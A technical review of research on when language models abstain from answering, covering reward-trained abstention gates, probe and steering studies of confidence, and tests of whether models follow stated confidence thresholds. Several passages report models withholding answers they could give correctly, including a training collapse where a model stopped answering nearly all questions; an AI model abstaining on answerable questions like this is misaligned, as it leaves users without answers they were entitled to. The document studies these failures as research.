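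There is also some evidence that the trained gate can help. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers that TruthRL chose to give on Qwen3-8B and used it to withhold some of those answers too. This combination roughly equalled TAPS on TriviaQA. On the other two sets of questions, it sometimes had a lower risk than TAPS at low coverage but did worse near the top of its coverage range. Its coverage cannot exceed TruthRL's, because the model wrote no answers to the remaining questions.

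A similar case arose earlier in image classification, where some researchers trained networks to reject images while learning to classify them and credited the improvement to the learned selection mechanism. Feng and colleagues (2023) found that such gains came from a more accurate classifier. They got lower error rates at every coverage they tested when they ignored the learned mechanism and selected images by the classifier's own scores.

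### Why trained gates settle at one answer rate

TAPS also keeps its threshold adjustable, whereas changing TruthRL's coverage requires retraining the model with a different reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, an abstention reward of a puts Chow's threshold at (1 + a)/2. Rewards of −0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 5%, 25%, 50% and 75%.

Zhang and colleagues found that the models hardly responded to these differences. When an abstention earned the same reward as an error, −1, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything. Raising the abstention reward to −0.9 cut its coverage sharply, and further increases up to 0 changed it little. In the main experiments, varying the reward between −0.5 and 0.5 changed coverage by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations. Coverage sometimes moved the wrong way. Llama answered 45.5% of PopQA at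 a reward of 0.5 and 38.2% at −0.5, where it should have guessed much more often.

Stable coverage isn't always a fault. If few of a model's answers have between a 25% and a 75% chance of being right, any threshold in that range will give about the same coverage. But this can't explain coverage that moves in the wrong direction. The problem also isn't universal. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama on CRAG with the same three rewards, raising the reward for abstaining lowered its coverage from 85% to 76% to 66%, as expected.

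*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways in which training can lose the intended threshold. One arises because GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has four abstentions, worth 0 each, and one wrong answer, worth −1. The average is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the wrong answer's adjusted score is (−1 + 0.2)/0.4 = −2. If the penalty is 9 points instead of 1, the average is −1.8, the standard deviation is 3.6 and the adjusted score is still −2. A lone right answer gets +2. When a model abstains so often that most groups contain at most one answer, the size of the penalty has no effect, and the threshold moves to 50% regardless of the intended value.

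The same arithmetic may explain the sudden drop that Zhang and colleagues saw. When abstaining earns a reward of −0.9, it scores only 0.1 points better than an error. But in a group of four abstentions and one wrong answer, dividing by the spread still gives the wrong answer the same adjusted score of −2.

The other mechanism can stop a model from answering at all. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, p the probability that its answer is right and λ the penalty for an error. The reward pushes the gate with a force proportional to

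a(1 − a) × [p − (1 − p)λ].

Developers usually also add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour. Che and colleagues show that the penalty's effect on the gate contains the same factor, a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. As the model stops answering, both the reward that might teach it to answer again and the penalty that should keep it near its starting behaviour lose their effect on the gate.

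This can happen only if answering everything loses points on average, as it does in the running example with a penalty of 3. Questions must also share a gating signal, so that learning to abstain on hard questions makes the model abstain on easy ones. The average reward then rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer watching it would see improvement as the model stopped answering.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a training mixture designed to meet the conditions. They tracked 500 separate questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had kept its ability to answer these questions even though it now abstained. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left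 everything else the same, the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model, in a single run, also collapsed within ten steps and stayed that way for about 6,000 more before it began answering again.

This is strong evidence that the mechanism exists, but the mechanism explains less about TruthRL, which doesn't lead models to abstain on every question. Qwen2.5-7B initially gets about 80% of PopQA questions wrong, so answering everything loses points, yet after TruthRL training it still answers about 20% of the questions. Che and colleagues note that TruthRL's default penalty is 1, which already puts the threshold at 50%, so GRPO's division can't change it. Their experiments also had the model choose between answering and abstaining with its first token, whereas TruthRL's models can reason first.

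### Ways to regain control

UCPO, which varies the reward for abstaining, was one response to the problem. It did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which counts against it, though they were proposing a rival method.

Another response is to train a separate model for each penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) did this with Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles and Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics. On the mathematics, the models became more cautious as the penalty rose.

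| Penalty for an error | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and lowered the share of right answers by only one percentage point. At a penalty of 10, most of the additional abstentions replaced answers that the unpenalised model got right. That isn't necessarily bad judgement, because at that penalty the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 91%.

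The training algorithm may be part of the reason for this success. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of scores, so the size of the penalty still affects training. Some collapse still occurred on the logic puzzles. The model with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything. The model with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but that rate fell to about 10% by step 300. A single model that was told the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it.

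Mohamadi and colleagues also provide evidence against selecting answers afterwards. Whenever errors carried a penalty, their models scored higher than a model that was trained to state its confidence and whose answers were then filtered by a confidence threshold. They didn't compare their models with filtering by semantic entropy or a probe, the methods that did best in Zhang and colleagues' work.

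Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question, rewarding both right answers and accurate confidence, and leaving abstention to a threshold the operator applies later. The reward for right answers has to carry more weight than the Brier score, which rewards accurate confidence. Otherwise the model can raise its total reward by getting more answers wrong. A model that is right 40% of the time and always has 40% confidence gets an average Brier penalty of 0.24, while one that is always wrong and has 0% confidence gets a penalty of 0. On the 1.5B model, this training raised accuracy from 43% to 69% and coverage from 47% to about 80%. The confidence came from a classifier reading the model's internal state, so the result doesn't show that a model would report its confidence equally well in words.

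Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, train a model to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right, instead of training it for calibration. Their method, RLSR, uses a reward derived from the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The model states its confidence in each answer, and the algorithm ranks a batch of answers by that confidence. In a batch of six, the least confident answer gains 0.17 points if it is right and loses 0.17 if it is wrong, while the most confident gains or loses 2.45. The model therefore does best by reserving its highest confidence for right answers. The confidence threshold for abstaining can still be adjusted.

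Luo and colleagues report that their method gives a substantially better trade-off between risk and coverage than training for accuracy alone or for accuracy and calibration together, including on kinds of task the model hadn't trained on. But the reward is also higher for right answers at every level of confidence, so some of the improvement may come from more accurate answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

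Training a separate component to decide when to abstain, while leaving the model unchanged, avoids this ambiguity. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small probe that estimates, as the model writes, the chance that its final answer will be right. The system stops the model when that chance falls below an adjustable threshold. On olympiad problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, the remaining answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 34% for simpler rules such as deciding from the question alone. Because the model's weights didn't change, the gain came from better choices about which attempts to let finish.

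## Does a model's decision to abstain follow its own confidence?

Davidov and colleagues' probe works because a model's internal state contains information about whether its answer will be right. The probe's success doesn't show that the model uses this information when it decides for itself whether to say "I don't know".

### Monitoring and control

To use information about whether its answers are right, a model needs both monitoring and control, two steps that Koriat and Goldsmith distinguished in people. Monitoring estimates the chance that an answer is right, and control uses that estimate to decide whether to give the answer. Either step can fail while the other works. A model with good monitoring but no control would give an answer even after assigning it a low probability. If only its monitoring were poor, it would withhold the answers it was least confident in, but many of those would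 be right.

If a model abstains more often when its confidence is low, low confidence may be the cause, or something else could produce both. For example, training may have taught the model to say "I don't know" when a question contains an unfamiliar name, such as that of an obscure chess player. Such questions also tend to produce low confidence, so low confidence and abstention would occur together even if neither affected the other.

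If "I don't know" is one of the available replies when researchers measure confidence, any probability the model gives to that reply leaves less for the answers. The measured confidence then already reflects the decision it is supposed to explain. To show that confidence drives the decision to abstain, researchers have to measure confidence without the "I don't know" option, compare it with rival explanations, and change it to see whether abstention changes.

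### Confidence measured before abstention was possible

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) attempted all three in a four-phase experiment. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and tested four models, none of which could reason in writing before answering. They left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

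In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. A model's confidence was measured as the probability it gave to its choice, after temperature scaling on a separate set of 1,000 questions. In a separate prompt, each model also saw its own answer and rated it in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, abstaining. If we treat the Phase 1 choices as forced answers, we can estimate J from the published shares. J is 0 when a model withholds answers at random. The estimate is rough because the models sometimes changed their preferred option between phases. GPT-4o kept the same one 82% of the time.

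| | Right in Phase 1 | Phase 2: right / wrong / abstained | Approximate J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% / 13.4% / 56.6% | 0.10 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% / 16.1% / 43.8% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% / 4.2% / 82.0% | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% / 31.2% / 27.2% | 0.06 |

Phase 1 confidence predicted Phase 2 abstention in all four models. For GPT-4o, a 10-point increase in confidence went with a drop of about 12 points in the chance of abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with three other predictors: the question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs; how closely text from Wikipedia matched the question; and ten numerical summaries of the question's wording and topic. They scored each with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. Confidence scored 0.106, and the others scored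 0.019, 0.005 and 0.017. When all the predictors were included in one statistical model, confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any other predictor.

Confidence was therefore the best predictor they tested, but it left most of the variation unexplained. Even all the predictors together reached only 0.139. The other predictors were also weak measures of what they were meant to measure. The Wikipedia search found nothing for 320 of the questions, and the ten summaries kept only 23% of the variation in their source data. None of the other predictors measured whether the model recognised the names in a question.

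The low values of J show that a gate can respond to confidence and still perform poorly. GPT-4o withheld 566 answers, of which about 337 would have been right. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 on these questions, and any score with that AUROC has at least one cut-off with a J of about 0.29 or more. GPT-4o's own decisions had a J of only about 0.10. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. The warning could have led a model to abstain even when one option looked likely.

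The ratings in words were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. Yet they improved the prediction of abstention in every model, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. For GPT-4o, they raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the ratings as a second kind of confidence, which evaluates an answer instead of producing it. Another possibility is that the ratings and the abstentions both depend on some cue that the other predictors did not capture, such as how obscure a question looks.

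### Changing the model's internal state

Phase 3 tested for causation by changing activations, the numbers that a network passes from one layer to the next. It used only Gemma 3 27B, so the experiment's most direct causal evidence comes from one model.

The technique, called activation steering, takes the average activations in two sets of cases, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the difference to the model's activations while it works on new questions. The two sets were 25 questions with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference could not simply reflect whether its answers were right. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28% of the time without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

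This is good evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in an answer. To build the direction, Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the model's confidence in its best option minus its confidence in the abstain option, so the direction includes the tendency to abstain. They used activations from Phase 2 because steering works best with a direction taken from the setting where it will be applied. A direction taken from Phase 1, when the model couldn't abstain, would have been a cleaner test of whether it represents confidence.

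The same problem affects their analysis of how the steering worked. They attribute 67% of its effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But their measure of the shift includes the probability of the abstain option, and the model abstains whenever that option is the most probable. The 67% therefore partly means that the model abstained more because abstaining had become more probable.

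Steering also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemma's answers were right 53.7% of the time at 93% coverage and 59.2% at 33.5%, the lowest coverage. Withholding answers to about another 60% of the questions therefore improved accuracy by only 5.5 points.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma's activations contain information about abstention that neither measure of confidence contains. They recorded the activations in Phase 1, just before Gemma answered, and used them to predict which questions it would abstain on in Phase 2. After they removed what both confidence measures could explain, the activations still separated those questions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.77. When they also accounted for difficulty, wording and the Wikipedia match, the AUROC fell only to 0.75. They don't know what the remaining information is.

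### How closely do models follow a stated threshold?

In Phase 4, the prompt told each model to answer only if it was more than T% confident, with T running from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. A model that was 80% confident and followed the instruction exactly would answer at every threshold below 80 and abstain at every threshold above it. Kumaran and colleagues estimated the threshold at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain when it was 80% confident. This threshold was 46% for GPT-4o, 53.5% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek.

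For GPT-4o, the fitted rule is roughly

switching threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. At 60% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when the prompt asked for only about 10%. Even at 100% confidence, the switching threshold was only about 82%. It therefore abstained too readily at every level of confidence. The switch was also gradual, and raising the stated threshold by 10 points made the answers only about 1.1 points more accurate.

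At average difficulty, the published coefficients give DeepSeek a switching threshold of about 96%, so it answered too readily. Its 76% looks close to ideal but leaves out the effect of difficulty, which amounts to assuming a question that GPT-4o never got right. Gemma hardly responded to the first version of the prompt. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's result depends on the wording they chose.

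These errors are compatible with the models using their confidence. For GPT-4o, Phase 1 confidence and the stated threshold had effects of nearly equal size on abstention, and adding confidence to the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24. This pattern fits a mechanism that roughly compares confidence with the threshold, since an exact comparison would make the switch between answering and abstaining much sharper. Together with Phase 2, this is the best evidence in the experiment that monitoring affects control, because the researchers measured confidence before the models could abstain.

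### Directions that turn abstention on and off

Two studies from November 2026 looked, without starting from confidence, for directions that control abstention. Lim and colleagues compared a model's activations on answerable and unanswerable questions in each of three datasets, then extracted the component that the three differences shared most. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

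Adding this direction made the models abstain on 78–100% of answerable questions that they had previously answered. On TriviaQA, which had played no part in finding the direction, the figure was 88–93%. A random direction of the same size raised abstention to at most 13% across all these tests. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect on unanswerable questions, where abstention fell from 100% to between 1% and 41%, depending on the model and dataset. A random direction reduced it only to between 56% and 95%. (Subtracting it also weakened refusals of harmful requests.)

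The direction therefore strongly affects abstention, but it doesn't make the models better at choosing when to abstain. The models had answered nearly all the TriviaQA questions without steering, and steering made them withhold those answers almost indiscriminately.

Steering also changes the content of the replies. Asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Llama falsely replied that there was no record of any such person, instead of withholding the answer "Cleopatra". On the three original datasets, 60% of Qwen's steered replies expressed doubt or rejected the question but still attempted an answer, and only 28% withheld an answer completely. If the direction acted only on the gate, it would change whether the generator's answer was released, but not the answer itself.

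Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, controlled the comparison more tightly by using pairs of questions that differed in a single phrase. To find a direction for missing knowledge, they replaced a real name with an invented one, changing "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" to "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" They found a direction for ambiguous questions the same way. In Qwen3-4B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.16, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical directions.

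Adding either direction made the model abstain more on questions that called for it, but also on answerable ones. Itai and colleagues didn't measure whether steering changed the accuracy of the answers, so their results can't show that the generator was unaffected. Their direction for missing knowledge also comes from comparing real names with invented ones, so it may track whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model knows who wrote the book.

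Training provides better evidence that the gate can change without the generator. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) gave reasoning models problems that lacked a necessary fact. In one, a payphone call gets cheaper after the sixteenth minute, but the initial rate is missing. When Qwen3-4B identified the missing fact in its written reasoning, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. These were failures of control, because the model's monitoring had worked, at least as far as its written reasoning shows.

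They then trained the model for ten updates on the payphone problem alone, teaching it to behave as it did when a prompt told it to abstain on unanswerable questions. Tested without that prompt on 744 other questions, it abstained on 86.1% of the unanswerable ones, up from 47.0%. It also abstained on 3.2% of the answerable ones, up from none. Adding the missing rate to the training problem eliminated the gain, so the gain depended on that fact being missing.

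Training didn't change how well the researchers could detect a missing fact from the model's activations, but it cut the rate at which the model noticed a gap and answered anyway by nearly a factor of ten. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and newly withheld answers could account for almost all of that drop. The model's control over when to answer therefore improved greatly, while its monitoring and its ability to answer stayed about the same. However, this test of control used unanswerable questions, whereas an ordinary question requires the model to judge whether its answer is right.

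### When a familiar name opens the gate

Claude may abstain without making such a judgement. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when features for known people or things suppress that default. Features are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. If a name is unfamiliar, nothing suppresses the default, and Claude says that it doesn't know.

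This mechanism can fail because recognising a name is different from knowing the answer to a question about it. A model may know a famous footballer well but have no information about the street where the footballer grew up. The familiar name can still switch off the default of abstaining, so the model has to write something and may invent a street. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes this misfire as one reason models might give false information about well-known figures while declining questions about obscure ones. According to Itai and colleagues' summary, Anthropic's researchers produced both unwarranted abstentions and hallucinations by changing the relevant features.

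*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found similar directions in other models. Steering with them made a model decline questions about familiar people and things, or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The researchers found the directions in a base model, before chat training, but steering with them also worked in the chat version. This suggests that chat training connected an existing signal of familiarity to the decision to abstain.

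The directions also disrupted the parts of the network that carry facts about a name to where the model writes its answer, so an unfamiliar name may affect the generator as well as the gate. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a small independent test in English and Arabic, found that steering still worked when the model's knowledge was wrong, so recognition doesn't depend on having the right answer. In Arabic, for example, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

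A later test shows that a strong internal signal that a name is unfamiliar doesn't make every model abstain. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examined Bielik, a family of Polish language models, and a related model. Even in a version with 1.5 billion parameters, a simple classifier reading the activations could tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet the models' 2,520 answers about athletes included only two abstentions and one hedged answer, even though 42 of the athletes didn't exist and the models knew nothing about another 42. The prompt required a one-sentence answer, which probably discouraged abstention.

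### Confidence or familiarity?

Some of Kumaran and colleagues' results are hard to explain by familiar names alone. They couldn't predict either measure of Gemma's confidence from its activations at the end of a question, before it had seen the options. Gemma had already seen the names in the question by then, so its confidence can't have come only from recognising them. But the options also contain names, and a model may prefer the one it recognises.

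Activations at that early point contained some information about whether Gemma would later abstain, even after the researchers accounted for confidence. They predicted abstention with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with about 0.75 once the model had read the options. Something in the question itself, perhaps its topic or a familiar name, therefore seems to have a modest effect, but most of the information appears when the model processes the possible answers.

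The two accounts may also apply to different tasks. A multiple-choice question supplies candidate answers, which the model can assess before deciding whether to abstain. With an open question, the model may have to begin its reply before it has worked out an answer, when familiarity is already available. Evidence that confidence guides abstention on multiple-choice questions therefore may not apply to open questions.

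A more direct test would use two questions about the same well-known person, one the model can answer and one it can't. A gate that relied only on the name would abstain equally often on both, while one that depended on the model's confidence in its answer would abstain more on the second. Tests that compare famous people with invented ones can't distinguish these gates, because either would do well on them.

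## Do models abstain because of the stakes or because of the wording?

A familiar name can lead a model to answer without judging whether its answer is right, and the wording of a prompt might affect its decision to abstain in the same way. Suppose a prompt states that each error loses 3 points and that the model may abstain, and the model then abstains more often than usual. It may have weighed the penalty against its chance of being right, or it may have reacted to the mention of abstaining. We can't tell which from the abstention rate alone.

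### What following a threshold requires

A model follows a stated threshold t if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right is above t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, breaks this into three requirements. Abstaining must be an available reply, the model must apply the threshold to a probability of being right, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and use it. An instruction such as "you may say 'I don't know'" meets only the first requirement, but it can by itself make a model abstain more often.

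Nobody can observe the model's own probability directly, but we can observe which questions it answers at each threshold. If stating a different threshold doesn't change that probability, a model that follows the rule can't answer a question at a high threshold after declining it at a lower one, so its coverage can't rise as the threshold rises. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right should pass at a threshold of 0.5 and fail at 0.75 and 0.9. In the running example, if the gate gives 700 answers at a threshold of 0.5, it must give at most 700 at 0.75, all from among the original 700.

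Passing these checks doesn't prove that a model follows the threshold. A model that always abstains passes both.

### One line against the whole range of thresholds

Moon applied the checks to 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The test had 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The prompt used the wording from Kalai and colleagues' open-rubric study. It told the model to abstain if its probability of being right was below t, and that an abstention earned t points.

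On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints.

| | No threshold stated | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, so coverage rose with the threshold, which breaks the first rule.

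The checkpoints also broke the second rule. Without the line, an average of 13.5% of questions received decisions across five thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.99, that no fixed probability could explain. The figure was 40% for the released version of OLMo 3. Some of these reversals could be noise, and stating a threshold might itself change a model's confidence, so not all of them are necessarily outright mistakes. The threshold would still be an unreliable control in either case.

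With the line, reversals were rare because the checkpoints withheld nearly every answer at every threshold. A model could do this and still be following the rule if it assigned almost all of its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. The released OLMo 3 withheld 483 of the 500 answers at a threshold of 0.5, and 32% of its forced answers to those questions were right. But when Moon asked the same model how likely its forced answers were to be right, it gave 90% or more for 93% of them, so its abstentions don't match its stated confidence.

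Other wording changes also had larger effects than the threshold. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A request to keep the reply to a few words produced 9%. Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55%. The "I abstain" line both names a reply and restricts the format, so either could have caused its effect. Since asking for brevity lowered abstention and giving permission raised it, naming the reply is the more likely cause.

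The threshold might have had no effect with the line because abstention was already at 93% and had little room to rise. Without the line, abstention started at 24%, so lack of room can't explain that result. Moon also tested eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Four of them abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

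### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no good estimate of the probability that its answer is right. To test this, Moon showed the model its own forced answer to each of 50 questions, stated a probability from 20% to 95% that the answer was right, gave the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

If the prompt gives a probability of 80%, the model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. At 40% it should abstain at both thresholds, and at 95% it should answer at both. Moon measured how much the chance of answering fell from the lower threshold to the higher one in cases where the right action changes, then subtracted the fall in cases where it doesn't. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

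A model whose switching points were all correct could still score only 0.22 on this measure if its chance of answering rose slowly with the stated probability. But these models' switching points were also wrong. The released OLMo 3's switching point, where it was equally likely to answer or abstain, was a stated probability of 55% when the threshold was 50%, 64% when it was 75%, and 68% when it was 90%. For the released Tulu 3, the estimated switching point fell as the threshold rose.

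Some models apply a threshold better when they have no answer of their own to consider. The average score rose to 0.18 when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question and gave only the numbers. The three Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51 with this prompt, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 when they saw their own answers. When Tulu 3 saw its answers, its decisions depended about as much on its own assessment of them as on the probability in the prompt, so that test didn't fully replace its estimate with the supplied one. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied probability, so its low score is better evidence that it fails to apply the threshold.

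Success on this test doesn't guarantee success on ordinary questions. Qwen3-14B could use a probability it was given, scoring 0.46, although on only 20 questions. When it had to judge its own answers, with the "I abstain" line and no supplied probability, its abstention rate rose only from 63% to 66% as the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9.

### Who decides what counts as an abstention?

The third requirement concerns which answers a model withholds. Moon compared the models' decisions to abstain with decisions based on P(True), the model's own judgement of its finished answer, at matched coverage. On average, the models withheld about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than they would have using P(True), so they seemed not to use all the information they had. But the result varied from 29 fewer to 19 more across checkpoints and depended heavily on how the replies were graded.

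The main grader was a language model using the standard SimpleQA instructions, which sort replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. A reply can count as not attempted if it discusses the subject but never commits to an answer. The alternative grader was a fixed rule that counted an abstention only if the first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "not sure". Without the "I abstain" line, 12.7% of replies at t = 0.75 were abstentions under both graders, and another 7.7% were abstentions only under the language model. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, the fixed rule missed nearly all the abstentions that the language model counted.

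Grading with the fixed rule instead of the language model changed the comparison with P(True) a great deal. Only four checkpoints had enough abstentions under the rule to be compared. On those four, the models withheld about 10 additional right answers per 100 abstentions according to the language model, and 30 according to the rule. In the comparison with P(IK), for which the model says in advance whether it knows the answer, the difference rose from almost zero to 17. The relation between decisions and stated confidence went from weakly positive to slightly negative.

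The method of identifying abstentions also affected scores. At a penalty of 3, the released OLMo 3 lost 0.27 points per question when the language model identified abstentions and 0.54 when the fixed rule did. Both figures use the same replies and forced answers.

The language-model grader judged content better than the fixed rule did. Moon labelled 300 replies without knowing which model or grader they came from, and a separate Claude model labelled them independently. On a random 240 of these, the language-model grader agreed with the final labels 97% of the time and the fixed rule 84%. On 60 replies chosen because the two graders disagreed, the language-model grader agreed 87% of the time and the fixed rule 10%. About a quarter of the released OLMo 3's undeclared abstentions were replies that stopped at the length limit, so they don't reflect a decision to withhold an answer.

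The "I abstain" line nearly eliminates this problem, since the two graders disagreed on only 0.4% of replies when it was included. Specifying the wording of an abstention therefore makes abstentions easy to count, but it also changes how often the model abstains. Without the line, all 12 checkpoints scored worse at t = 0.75 under either grader than they would have by always abstaining.

### Moving the threshold outside the model

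The operator can apply the threshold t if the model doesn't. Moon told each model never to abstain, obtained P(True) for each answer, converted it into an estimated probability that the answer was right, and released the answer only if that estimate was above t. Under this rule, raising t cannot increase coverage for any model.

P(True) isn't a calibrated probability, so it has to be converted to one with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to answers already marked right or wrong. In the first test, the marked answers came from the evaluation questions, which were split so that no answer's estimate depended on its own mark. The table compares this external threshold with the "I abstain" line. The last column shows the average score minus the score for always abstaining, both under the payoffs of Chow's rule.

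| Threshold | Method | Coverage | Accuracy on answers given | Points above always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "I abstain" line | 7% | 82% | +0.025 |
| 0.5 | External threshold | 46% | 71% | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | "I abstain" line | 9% | 84% | +0.008 |
| 0.75 | External threshold | 17% | 82% | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | "I abstain" line | 8% | 81% | −0.005 |
| 0.9 | External threshold | 4% | 89% | +0.001 |

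At 0.5 the external threshold was clearly better, leading in all 12 checkpoints. With it, the models answered over six times as many questions, and their answers were still accurate enough to be worth giving. It is unclear whether it also selected better answers. When Moon used P(True) to select only as many answers as the models gave with the line, the selected answers were 2 to 4 points more accurate, which could be chance.

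At 0.75, the external threshold led by 0.004 points, but the 95% interval, from −0.004 to 0.010, included zero. At 0.9, its lead was just distinguishable from zero, but grading about three replies per checkpoint differently would erase it.

The method did worse when the marked answers came from a different set of questions. With a conversion fitted on TriviaQA, the external threshold kept answers to 29% of the PopQA questions at t = 0.75 and scored 0.066 points below always abstaining. These figures imply that about 52% of those answers were right, although each had a converted score above 75%. The method also scored below the "I abstain" line, by 0.071 points at t = 0.75 and by 0.024 points at t = 0.5, though the smaller difference could be chance.

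The conversion never changes the order of the answers, so worse ranking didn't cause the failure. The same P(True) meant a higher chance of being right on TriviaQA than on PopQA, so the cut-off fell in the wrong place. In the opposite direction, a conversion fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA but still beat the line by 0.104 points at t = 0.5. An operator who can't obtain marked answers to the questions users ask therefore has no assurance that a threshold of 0.75 means a 75% chance of being right.

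The number of marked answers also matters. In a separate test on the released OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, an external threshold fitted on 100 marked answers did worse than always abstaining, while one fitted on 200 did slightly better.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon also tried to train the released OLMo 3 to follow stated thresholds, using about 2,300 TriviaQA questions and thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model learned to answer when its converted P(True) was above the stated threshold and to say "I don't know" otherwise. The training also had it answer every question when the prompt stated no threshold or told it never to abstain.

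The trained model answered 31% of the test questions at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.9. At thresholds it hadn't seen in training, it answered 4% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.75, falling as it should. But at 0.3, also unseen, it answered only 17%, when it should have answered more than at 0.5. At 0.75 it did no better than if it had always abstained.

Two training thresholds may have been too few, especially since at 0.9 the model should have answered only 3% of the training questions. Moon therefore trained another version on four thresholds: 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Its coverage fell steadily, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and only 0.1% of questions received inconsistent decisions, compared with 14.6% before. It also beat always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, which were not used in training. It still failed a test Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions at each new threshold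 didn't match the training rule for that threshold better than the rule for a neighbouring one. Moon acknowledges that this requirement is stricter than following the threshold, so the result is better than "failed" suggests.

Sensitivity to wording was the more serious weakness. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the first trained model's coverage at the 0.75 threshold from 1% to about 94%, and that of the version trained on four thresholds from about 6% to 93%. The original model answered 97% of questions with the added line, so training had taught it to abstain with one wording but hadn't removed its tendency to answer when asked to be brief. When the prompt stated penalties instead of thresholds, the first trained model answered 32–42% of questions and didn't answer less as the penalty grew.

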